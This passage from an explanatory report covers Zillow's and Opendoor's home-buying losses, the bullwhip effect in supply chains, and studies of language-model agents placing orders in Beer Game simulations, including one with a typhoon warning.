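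These figures come from the paper's July 2022 revision. Buchak and colleagues have since rewritten the abstract, keeping the main conclusions but replacing the 5% with "a positive gross spread". In an article for Columbia Business School, Piskorski says the paper is forthcoming in the Journal of Political Economy and puts the average purchase discount at 3%. He also says that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can make an iBuyer's market share collapse. On a $300,000 house, 5% is $15,000, the amount in the worked example.

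The 2022 revision simulates a market in which an ordinary listing sells in about 30 days. Few owners of good houses in that market were willing to sell to an iBuyer at a discount for a faster sale, and about 80% of the houses that the iBuyer judged to be good needed repairs. The real market had sped up in a similar way. In June 2021 the typical listing found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues decline to say why Zillow expanded, but argue that losses were to be expected from expanding when houses were selling so fast.

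Their account explains why 2021 was a bad year to expand, but it does not easily explain the size of Zillow's losses. In the 2022 version of the model, a hidden fault costs only $1,490. Even if 80% of Zillow's houses had one, the average cost would be about $1,200, or 0.3% of a $400,000 house, while Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on its unsold homes. Adverse selection could account for much more of this loss if Zillow's valuation errors were far larger than those of iBuyers in 2018. That is plausible in a market as fast-moving as 2021's, but the explanation would then depend on forecasting errors again. The model also has no trend in prices, so it cannot show what happens when price growth hides a poor selection of houses and then slows.

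The overlays cost Zillow extra money on every house it bought, but they probably did not make the selection worse. In both the worked example and the model, higher offers bring in more owners of good houses.

### Opendoor after Zillow's exit

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, stayed in the business but lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates jumped and the market weakened before it could resell the houses it had bought. It then became much more careful. In the third quarter of 2025 it bought 1,169 homes, down from 3,504 a year earlier, according to Real Estate News' *Opendoor CEO Kaz Nejatian* (2025), and it still lost $90 million.

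A new management team, much of which had arrived during that quarter, concluded that the caution had been a mistake. "These are the results of the old Opendoor," said the interim finance chief, Christy Schwartz, in The Real Deal's *Opendoor dismisses third quarter loss, looks ahead to new era* (2025). The financial site Barchart reported that the new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, argued that a company that stops buying also loses "the ability to manage your inventory mix". This has some support in theory, because the owners of good houses are the first to reject low offers. Buying fewer homes also leaves Opendoor with fewer sales to cover its fixed costs.

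Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House*, its November 2025 results announcement, set a goal of breaking even by the end of 2026 "on a twelve-month go-forward basis". Opendoor measures this by adjusted net income, which leaves out stock awards and some other items. "Go-forward" means the twelve months after the deadline, so judging at the end of 2026 whether Opendoor has met the goal will require a forecast.

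Purchases then quadrupled within a year. The table combines figures from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) with those for the latest quarter from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Listed for over 120 days | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 51% | 7.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 33% | 7.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10% | 10.0% |
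| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9% | 9.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 18% | 3.7% |

Until June 2026 the new approach seemed to be working. The share of homes that had been on the market for more than 120 days fell from 51% to 9%, which Opendoor presented as a sign of healthier inventory. But fast buying lowers this share whatever the quality of the houses, because a house bought in May cannot have been on sale for 120 days by the end of June. Slow buying raises it, so the 51% was also weaker evidence against the old management than it looked.

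In August Nejatian said that Opendoor would reach its breakeven goal if it kept up its second-quarter volumes and margins, without "margin expansion, or a housing-market recovery". He was using the profit on homes already sold to predict the profit on homes just bought, as Zillow had done in August 2021. The next quarter's gross margin was 3.7%. It would have been about 9% if Opendoor had not written down its unsold homes by $53 million. The company's net loss grew to $218 million, and its revenue rose 11.7% from a year earlier, short of the 20% or more it had forecast. 24/7 Wall St. reports that management now admits to being behind on the breakeven goal and blames a slower housing market.

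The market did slow. *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) reports that Offerpad, a much smaller rival, also missed its revenue forecast after mortgage rates rose quickly late in the quarter. Offerpad responded by buying fewer homes. Opendoor bought more than in the previous quarter, but it had already committed to many of those purchases, with 2,310 homes under contract when the quarter began.

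Opendoor announced in August that it had signed 6,908 purchase contracts in the second quarter of 2026 after spending $5 million on marketing. The last time it signed more than 6,000 in a quarter, in the spring of 2022, it had spent $81 million. Opendoor credited a better product, and that may be right, but offers that were too generous would also have brought in more sellers with less marketing. The contracts alone don't show which explanation is right, but the resale prices of those homes will.

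The results so far don't show that either caution or the expansion was a mistake, and one quarter in which mortgage rates jumped is a harsh test of the expansion. Opendoor wrote down about $7,000 for each home it still held, compared with roughly $31,000 at Zillow in 2021.

### What Opendoor's record says about Zillow

Opendoor, an experienced iBuyer, lost more than a billion dollars in 2022 when the market turned, so Zillow's fear of unpredictable prices was reasonable. But Opendoor's losses do not show that unpredictable prices caused Zillow's own losses, because house prices were still rising when Zillow closed its home-buying business.

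Opendoor's survival doesn't show that Zillow should have kept buying homes. By June 2026, Opendoor had lost a total of $5.4 billion since its founding. It had no other large business to fall back on, while Zillow earned advertising revenue from its popular website.

It is more useful to compare Zillow and Opendoor in the summer of 2021, when they faced the same market. Other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases late that year, according to Buchak and colleagues, which suggests that some of them saw the danger. Property records like those the researchers used could show what Zillow and Opendoor paid for similar houses in the same neighbourhoods that July and August, and what those houses later sold for. If both companies lost money on them, the market was probably too hard to forecast. If only Zillow did, its offers were at fault, though the records would not show whether the model or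 the overlays had made them too high.

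## How do small changes in demand become large swings in orders?

Zillow and Opendoor each lost money on their own purchases. In a supply chain, companies can also disrupt one another through the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step from the shop to the factory. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that Procter & Gamble noticed distributors' diaper orders varying more than consumers' purchases could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' printer orders swung more than customer demand, and orders to the company's chip division swung even more.

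### The Beer Game

The usual demonstration is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester of MIT devised in the late 1950s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they receive beer, ship what the stage below has ordered and decide how much to order from the stage above, except that the factory decides how much to brew. Because orders and shipments take time, beer usually arrives about four weeks after a player orders it. Teams pay $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case owed to a customer. The players try to minimise their team's total cost without talking to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

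*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) analyses how people play a supply-chain game in which customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week for the rest of the game. Sterman's 1987 working paper of the same name covers 11 games played by 44 students and executives. On average, retailers' orders peaked in week 16, and factories' orders peaked in week 20 at 32 cases. The factories' orders had risen by 28 cases a week, seven times the 4-case rise in customer demand.

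Most teams ran out of beer and then had far too much. Their costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. When the organisers asked players to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a large rise followed by a fall. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings, and some refused to believe the real figures.

### Forgetting what is already on order

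Some overshoot is unavoidable. When sales rise permanently, stock keeps falling until larger deliveries arrive, so a retailer has to order more than it sells for a while to refill its shelves. For example, two beer retailers each want to keep 12 cases in stock. Deliveries take exactly four weeks, and the supplier never runs out. The careful retailer orders enough to bring its total beer, in stock and on order, to 12 cases plus four weeks of current sales. The forgetful retailer ignores what is already on order, and orders its current sales plus the number of cases its stock is below 12. Negative stock means beer owed to customers.

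| Week | Careful: order | Careful: stock | Forgetful: order | Forgetful: stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 | 24 | −4 |
| 9 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| 13 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| 14 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 52 |

Both retailers' orders first peak at 24 cases, but the careful one places a single large order and is back to normal by week 9. The forgetful one responds to the same shortage again every week until its first large delivery arrives. It ends up with 52 cases, orders nothing for eight weeks, runs short again and then orders as many as 32. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) draws the same distinction with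 a simulated manufacturer. A lasting rise in demand makes a temporary overshoot inevitable, but repeated swings come from neglecting the delay.

Sterman's players behaved more like the forgetful retailer. On average, they took account of only 34% of the beer they had on order. One factory player ignored it and tried to make up about two-thirds of any shortage each week. His or her orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later held 69 unwanted cases. A factory player on another team counted everything on order. That player's orders swung less than the distributor's, so one careful player could dampen the swings at that stage.

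Sterman also replaced each player with a formula fitted to that player's own orders. The formula was more consistent than the player but kept the same bad habits, so costs fell by only about 5%. With better settings, the same formula would have cut costs by about 90%. A company that automates its buyers' existing behaviour should therefore expect to keep most of their mistakes. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) notes that language models make the same ordering mistake. The next section covers how they play the game.

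### Four causes that don't require a mistake

Lee and colleagues argue that sensible managers can produce the bullwhip effect as well. They start from an ideal case in which a shop has no reason to update its forecast, its supplier never runs out, placing an order has no fixed cost and prices never change. The shop's best policy is then to order exactly what it has just sold, so its orders vary no more than its sales. Relaxing these conditions one at a time gives four causes of amplification:

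- Forecasting: after a busy week, the shop expects more busy weeks, so it replaces what it sold and also orders extra to raise its stock.
- Rationing: when goods are scarce and the supplier shares them out in proportion to orders, a shop that wants 100 units and expects to get half of its order asks for 200.
- Batching: if each order has a fixed cost, a shop that sells a steady 10 units a week may order 40 every fourth week and nothing in between.
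- Price changes: shops stock up during a discount and order little afterwards.

Lee and colleagues suggest that forecasting could explain much of what happens in the Beer Game. Nobody tells the players that demand will settle at eight cases, so they can reasonably treat a sudden jump as a sign of more to come. The researchers accept that players also forget what they have ordered, but they think companies will gain more from changing how they share information and set prices than from retraining buyers.

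*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) tested this by removing all four causes. Its version of the game had constant prices, no fixed ordering costs, unlimited factory capacity and no customers competing for the same beer. All 44 players, who were business students, were also told that customers would buy anything from 0 to 8 cases each week with equal probability, and this stayed written on a board throughout the game. In theory, each player should simply have passed on the orders they received, and the bullwhip effect should have disappeared.

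The variance of orders, which is their average squared distance from the mean, still rose in 27 of the 33 links between one stage and the next. Every player gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. Having ten fewer cases in stock raised the average player's order by about 2.4 cases, while having ten fewer on order raised it by only 0.3. In a less formal session with 20 logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, variance still rose in about 75% of the links.

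Some extra stock may be sensible, because a distributor who knows what customers will buy still doesn't know what a nervous wholesaler will order. But that uncertainty does not justify ignoring beer already on its way.

Croson and Donohue then ran the game with 44 other students, who could see everyone's stock levels on a screen. The extra information helped mostly by steadying the orders of distributors and factories, probably because they could see stock problems developing closer to the customer. But the variance of orders rose in 23 of the 33 links between stages of the supply chain, and 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to the orders they had already placed.

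### How much forecasting alone can amplify demand

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much forecasting amplifies changes in demand. In their model, a retailer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. Each week, it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on order, up to L weeks of forecast demand, where L is the lead time, the number of weeks between placing an order and receiving it.

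Suppose L is 4 and p is 8, and weekly sales rise from 4 cases to 8 in week 5 and stay there. The eight-week average rises from 4 to 4.5, so the retailer's target rises from 16 cases to 18. The retailer orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 2 more to reach the new target. In week 6 the average rises to 5, and the retailer again orders 10. It keeps ordering 10 a week through week 12, when the average reaches 8, and then orders 8 a week. The wholesaler applies the same rule to the retailer's orders, and each stage above it does the same with the orders it receives. For simplicity, orders in the table reach the next stage immediately.

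| Cases per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–12 | Weeks 13–20 | Weeks 21–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 17.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 24.25 | −2.75 | 10.75 |

Everyone in this chain counts the goods on order and follows a reasonable rule, yet the factory multiplies its beer output by six when sales double. Its output then falls below zero, which is possible because the model lets companies return surplus stock for free.

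The same rule gives a formula for ordinary random demand. With L = 4 and p = 8, each order equals 1.5 times this week's demand minus 0.5 times the demand of eight weeks ago. If weekly demands are independent of one another, the variance of orders is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of demand. In general:

order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The two sides are equal for the rule described here, but the ratio can be higher if the retailer also keeps a safety stock that it adjusts based on its recent forecast errors.

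Chen and colleagues' book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, extends the formula to longer chains. If the retailer shares its sales data, every stage can forecast from what customers buy, and the lead times add up. With two stages of four weeks each, L is 8 and the ratio is 5. If the wholesaler sees only the retailer's orders, the ratios multiply, giving at least 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. With four such stages, the ratio is 13 with shared data and at least 39 without. Sharing data reduces the amplification most in long chains, but even perfect sharing doesn't eliminate it.

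These figures assume fixed lead times, suppliers that always deliver, and the same forecasting method at every stage. They also assume free returns, which is unrealistic, though simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes little difference. The assumption that each week's demand is independent matters more, because the minimum ratio is lower when busy weeks tend to follow each other.

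A retailer can also reduce the amplification by averaging demand over a longer period. With p = 26, a four-week lead time gives a ratio of about 1.36, but the forecast then takes half a year to catch up fully with a lasting rise in sales. A more sophisticated forecast can increase the amplification. Chen and colleagues show that when demand has no trend, a retailer whose forecast includes one will place more variable orders than a retailer who uses the same kind of forecast without it.

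The swings can appear even when software applies such rules and nobody panics. Amar's *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulated a supply chain of four companies. When a script followed a textbook ordering rule, the variance of orders was about 6 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier. A script that passed on each order unchanged produced no amplification and still filled every customer order. The games lasted only 12 periods, so the ratios are noisy. Demand was also fairly steady. Passing orders on would work less well if sales rose permanently, because nobody would order extra to replace the lost stock.

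### Cisco and Nike in 2001

Parts were scarce in 2000 and customers faced long waits, so Cisco, which makes networking equipment, committed to buying components well in advance. In the quarter that ended in April 2001, its sales fell to $4.73 billion from $6.75 billion the quarter before, and it recorded a charge of about $2.25 billion for excess inventory.

Part of the problem was forecast error. Telecoms companies and internet start-ups cut their spending when the dot-com boom ended, and the trade magazine CIO reported later in 2001 that Cisco had not modelled what would happen if its growth stopped. CIO also reported that some orders had never represented real demand, because customers who feared a long wait had ordered similar equipment from Cisco and its competitors, planning to keep whichever arrived first. This resembles the rationing problem that Lee and colleagues describe, and Sterman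 calls such duplicates "phantom orders".

A model trained on Cisco's order book would have counted the duplicate orders as sales, however accurate its statistics. Deposits or cancellation fees might have discouraged duplicates, and the number of cancelled orders would help show how common they were. It is unclear how much of the $2.25 billion came from duplicates and how much from the collapse in real demand.

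Nike's trouble had a different cause. In February 2001 the company warned that its profits would fall short of expectations, and blamed problems with new demand-planning software from i2 Technologies. It estimated the lost sales at around $100 million. CIO magazine reported in 2004 that the system had ordered thousands too many Air Garnett basketball shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans.

Much of the evidence points to a faulty installation as the cause of these apparent forecasting mistakes. Nike had heavily customised the software and connected it to older systems that stored data differently, and the software ran slowly and crashed. Press reports at the time said Nike had placed some orders twice, once through the old system and once through the new one. Customers' fear of shortages did not cause these duplicates. i2 said Nike had not followed its installation advice, while Nike blamed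 the software, and each company had an interest in blaming the other. Running the same forecasting method on clean data would have shown whether the method was also at fault.

### Do real industries amplify demand?

Amplification is less common in US industry data than the Beer Game and the formula might suggest. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of the goods flowing into each industry with the variance of its sales. It found amplification in wholesale industries, but generally not in retail or in most manufacturing. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth it. A toy factory, for example, can build up stock for Christmas over the year instead of making everything in November.

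The results depend partly on whether the data include seasonal patterns. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) reports that 39 of the 75 industries amplified swings in demand in the ordinary data, and 61 did so after seasonal patterns were removed. Removing them makes sense for studying unexpected changes in demand, but a factory still benefits when its customers smooth out a predictable rush.

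Industry totals can also hide amplification by individual companies. Suppose two shops each sell 10 units a week and order 20 every other week, in alternate weeks. Each shop's orders alternate between 20 and 0, but their combined orders are a steady 20 a week. Cachon and colleagues acknowledged that companies could amplify demand even when their industry did not, and called for research on individual firms.

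Bray and Mendelson studied quarterly data on 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that about two-thirds amplified swings in demand. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* (2016) linked US buyers to their suppliers and estimated that variability grew by an average of 90% from buyer to supplier. The pairs came from suppliers' disclosures about their major customers, so they may not be typical, though the researchers tried to correct for this.

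Aggregation hides part of the effect, but the amplification within a typical company is still modest. In Bray and Mendelson's data, the median company added 6.7% to the variance of its demand and the average company added 15.8%, compared with 150% in the worked example. These figures probably understate the weekly swings that suppliers face, because quarterly company totals average over many weeks and products.

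About a third of the companies did not amplify demand, which Bray and Mendelson's model can explain. When changing the production rate is expensive compared with holding stock or running short, a company does best to smooth its orders. When the reverse is true, amplifying demand can be cheapest for the company, although its suppliers bear some of the cost. A high ratio of order variance to sales variance is therefore a reason to investigate an ordering system, but not proof that it is making mistakes.

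## Do AI agents avoid these swings when they place the orders?

Sometimes they do. In simulated supply chains, recent language models often have lower costs than teams of students, and some pass orders along without amplifying them. But the same model can do well in one game and badly in an identical rerun, and a warning of possible trouble can make its ordering worse. Most of the evidence comes from versions of the Beer Game in which AI agents replace the four players.

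### Lower average costs than student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, gave all four roles to AI agents running on the same language model. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates who had played under the same conditions. The best set-up used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a spending cap and a weekly report of what customers were buying, and its costs were 67% lower than the average student team's. Without the cap and the report, costs were 35% lower than the students' with Llama 4 Maverick and 33% lower with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

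The students' average cost is a weak benchmark because a few teams with very high costs pull it up. The researchers dropped one team that had run up costs of about $209,000, and the other eleven averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. The median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 without help, which beat the students' average but not their median. Four of the eleven teams also beat the best Llama set-up, which averaged $1,063.

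The variability of orders follows the same pattern. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran each set-up 32 times. The variance of orders averaged 39 in chains of DeepSeek-V3 agents, compared with 8,434 among human teams in an earlier study, but the medians were almost equal, at 19 and 20. The agents' main advantage over people may be having fewer disastrous games, rather than ordering better in a typical one.

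The choice of model greatly affected costs. GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason step by step before answering, ran up more than twice the costs of the average student team, and replacing it with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Long and colleagues noticed that the newer models often ordered enough to bring stock up to a target level, like the retailer in Chen and colleagues' model. The older models often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the failures of GPT-4o mini are mostly of historical interest. A bigger model doesn't necessarily order better, either. A small model from the Qwen family ran up about a third of the costs of GPT-5 mini when neither had any help.

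The researchers also tested three ways of helping the agents. The table gives the change in average cost from each one.

| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on spending | −39% | −25% | −41% |
| Weekly report of customer demand | −38% | −18% | −25% |
| More specific instructions | −44% | +22% | −15% |

The more specific instructions told agents to minimise a weighted average of the costs of unmet orders and of holding stock, instead of just "total costs". Long and colleagues call the effect on stronger models negligible. GPT-5 mini's 22% rise in costs looks more than negligible, but costs varied so much between runs that it could be chance. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's demand alone.

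### Identical games with different results

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so two games with identical customers and instructions can turn out differently. In 2026 the same group repeated a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 a game, but its worst game cost $8,644. Llama 4 Maverick's costs averaged $4,026, and its worst game cost $8,912.

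Averages can hide this risk. Suppose an agent costs $1,000 in each of nine games and $11,000 in the tenth. Its average cost of $2,000 is lower than that of a rule that always costs $2,500. But a company runs its supply chain only once, and one that can afford to lose only $5,000 would go bankrupt if that run went like the tenth game.

The differences between identical games also grew from the retailer up to the factory, and over the weeks. The researchers call this "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect starts with changes in customer demand, but here the agents' own inconsistency grew even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

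To see why, suppose a retailer's agent aims for one extra case of stock this week for no good reason, then returns to its usual target. It orders one case too many this week and one too few the next. If these random changes in its target have variance σ² and are independent from week to week, they add 2σ² to the variance of its orders. The wholesaler can't tell them from real changes in demand, so its forecasts amplify them, and its own inconsistency comes on top. In a simplified model, the group proved that the variance of orders at stage k is at least

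2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here θ is each stage's target for stock on hand and on order, in weeks of forecast demand, and λ is the weight that its forecast gives to the latest order it received. With θ = 5 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 4.1. If each agent's target varies with a standard deviation of one case, the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cases and the factory's at least 13.5, even though customers buy the same amount every week. A smoother forecast, with λ = 0.05, lowers the factory's minimum to 4.2 cases. Like the formula in the previous section, this one assumes that companies can return surplus stock for free.

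To prevent the costly games, the researchers asked the model the same question 10 and then 100 times per decision and used its most common answer, but costly games still occurred. They think the agents had no sound ordering policy to begin with, so asking again mostly reproduced mistakes such as overreacting to shortages or ignoring goods on order.

Amar found similar instability in MANGO Arena, the four-company simulation from the previous section. Three small models each played 12-period games with three sequences of customer demand, with and without a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. Amar then replayed the fire games with one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, using the same demand. The variance of the retailer's orders, relative to demand, changed by at most 35% between the two runs, but the supplier's changed by a factor of up to 17, from 8 to 134.

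Variation on this scale can reverse a study's conclusions. The fire seemed to make almost no difference to how much the factory amplified demand in the first round, but seemed to multiply the amplification by about six in the second. Three demand sequences are too few to tell which result is closer to the truth, and technical failures affected some of the first-round games that had no fire.

In the first round, 30 of 576 requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna produced no usable answer, and the software recorded each one as an order of zero and a rule violation. Amar now counts failed requests separately. A company whose ordering software did the same could run out of stock because of a rate limit, and then blame the model's judgement.

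### What made the orders steadier

A spending cap lowered the agents' costs and made them more consistent. The 2026 experiments limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, which roughly halved the variation between games with the small Qwen model. The experiments also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it is more likely to repeat choices that led to good results.

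| Qwen agents | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Joint training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training produced the lowest costs, but the cap improved consistency about as much without changing the model. However, the experimenters knew total demand in advance, and a real company has to guess it. A cap that is too high won't stop panic buying, and one that is too low will keep the agent from responding when sales really do double.

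In the joint training, the four roles shared one model, which learned from every role's experience in games with random demand. The researchers then tested it on the standard game, in which demand jumps from four cases to eight. They tried rewarding agents for low costs across the whole chain, but the version that worked best based the reward for each order on the later costs of the agent that placed it. Sharing the model seems to have mattered more than sharing the reward. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training.

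When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger reasoning model to just one agent, either the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that company's own costs fell but the total for the chain rose. The upgraded agent still couldn't see what customers were buying, so it responded more skilfully to misleading orders. The total cost was lowest when they upgraded all four agents and let them see one another's stock and unmet orders.

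Cooperation can also fail because a step is missing from the code. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer over 150 days. In the "collaborative" version, the manufacturer ordered goods on the retailer's behalf, but the code had no step that shipped them to the retailer. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer ran out, and the chain often met less than 5% of customer demand. After Dhar added the missing step and raised the stock targets, the chain met all customer demand.

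This is weak evidence about how language models behave. The hoarding came from Dhar's replenishment rules, and the non-AI system that did better was a weak comparison because it still met only about 11% of demand. In the final experiment, an ordinary Python function stood in for the model's text generation, and the AI component retrieved strategies that Dhar had written in advance. The simulation is better evidence that a company should check where its stock goes before letting an AI agent place its orders.

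### A warning of a typhoon

Joo and colleagues tested newer models, including two from Anthropic's Claude family, on a problem that a fixed formula can't easily handle. In their 40-day game, goods moved from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all the agents learned that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17. An update on day 15 raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. These probabilities were accurate. If the port closed, it stayed shut for three days and then took about 12 more days to clear the queue.

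Even a well-designed rule benefited only slightly from the warning. A scripted rule that stocked up a little at the importer cut costs by about 1% on average. When every company stocked up, even by a small amount, costs rose because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock just before its supply stopped.

Most of the AI agents stocked up everywhere. The table shows how each model did over ten sequences of customer demand. The last column compares the average cost with and without warnings, counting both the times the port closed and the times it stayed open.

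| Model | Cost in normal weather, compared with scripted rule | Share of goods on order that agents took into account | Change in cost from warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 69–90% | +3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 47–80% | +4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 52–84% | +7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | at most 27% | +16% |

The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, but both Claude models did worse with the warnings on all ten demand sequences. On average, the warnings saved no model money, even when the port did close. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler kept ordering more from an importer that could not restock. When the port closed after the 70% update, the importer's total unmet orders over the game were three times as large as without a warning.

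Opus ordered more extra stock than Sonnet before the closure but lost much less, so overreaction to the warning does not fully explain the losses. Sonnet ordered later, when the goods could no longer get through in time, and took little account of what it had already ordered. Sterman's human players took account of 34% of their goods on order, which is less than the other three models did but more than Sonnet did.

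These results may not apply to the same models in other conditions. Joo and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort and used one wording of the instructions. Because they asked for each decision only once, they can't separate the models' inconsistency from the effect of different demand sequences. Showing each agent a running total of its stock plus goods on order might also have helped it order better.

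### Why the studies disagree

In normal weather, none of Joo and colleagues' four chains amplified customer demand. This seems to contradict the other studies.

| Study | Models | Length | What agents knew about demand | Amplification without a disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and older models | 20 weeks | Nothing in advance | Strong in older models, weaker in newer ones |
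| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 20 weeks | Anything from 0 to 8, equally likely | Yes |
| Amar | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna | 12 periods | Retailer saw a forecast range | 7 to 18 times at the retailer |
| Joo and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40 days | Anything from 0 to 8, equally likely | None |

Stronger models are one likely reason for the improvement. Joo and colleagues used the same demand as Jiang and colleagues, but with models about a year newer. But they also asked agents to minimise the cost of the whole chain, while Jiang and colleagues asked them to minimise their own. Running the newer models with the older instructions would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

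The contrast with MANGO Arena is partly due to the difference in demand between the two games. Amar's agents tended to order in batches, and two of the three models ordered nothing in about half of their decisions. If an agent orders two periods' worth of goods every other period, its orders in Joo and colleagues' game alternate between 8 and 0, with a variance of 16. Demand has a variance of 6.7, so the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 2.4. In MANGO Arena, the same agent's orders alternate between 24 and 0, with a variance of 144. If demand there is spread evenly between 9 and 15, it has a variance of 4 and the ratio is 36, or 15 times as high.

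Steady orders can also produce poor results. Sonnet's orders varied less than customer demand in normal weather, yet its chain cost 77% more than the scripted rule. Each day it corrected less than a tenth of any gap in its stock, which kept its orders steady but left the chain holding too much. In MANGO Arena, batching did little harm to customers, who received at least 94% of what they ordered in every game, but the companies usually scored worse than under simple scripts. Total cost and the worst run are more useful measures than amplification alone.

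The studies also disagree about whether sharing information helps. Long and colleagues found that showing agents stock levels or goods on order helped little and often increased the swings. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing every company's stock and unmet orders made orders steadier with all their models. Jiang's agents already had the range of demand, which may have made another company's shortage easier to interpret. The two groups also used different models and instructions, so a company would need to test whether the information it plans to share steadies the orders of the agents it plans to use.

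### From simulations to real orders

All these games have simple, fixed rules. There is one product, and shipped goods always arrive. Nobody renegotiates a price, enters a delivery twice or, as Cisco's customers did, orders from two suppliers and cancels one. An agent that does well has shown that it can manage stock when its information is correct. The agents may also recognise the exercise, since textbooks have discussed the Beer Game and its solution for decades. Joo and colleagues left the game's name out of their instructions for this reason, but the instructions in the 2026 experiments with Qwen and GPT-5 mini included it.

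Simulations with fixed rules can also understate how useful agents can be. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a test involving a top sold by H&M, in which some shipments never arrived. A standard formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units in stock or on the way. A language model identified several shipments as long overdue, treated only 390 units as real and ordered 210. Counting everything on order, as the best players do in the ordinary Beer Game, was a mistake in this test. The paper also includes a case in which the model inferred too much from its data, so the H&M example doesn't show that its overrides help on average.

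There is much less evidence from working companies. Microsoft's *Agentic AI is reshaping retail economics* (2026) describes an unnamed retailer that cut its planning staff from 50–60 people to 40–50 "while maintaining performance" after AI took over decisions about restocking and which goods to send to each store. Microsoft sells AI services, and it gives no figures for that retailer's stock, shortages or worst weeks. Modern Retail reported in June 2026 that the instrument retailer Guitar Center still used traditional purchase orders with its suppliers, although it saw opportunities for AI.

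No controlled test of AI agents placing a company's orders has come to light for 2026, though companies may have run private trials. A convincing test would randomly assign similar shops or products to either agents or the existing system, and run long enough to include a supply disruption. It would also need to track suppliers' costs, because an agent can keep one company's shelves full at low cost while making its suppliers' orders more erratic.

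## What happens when pricing algorithms respond to each other?

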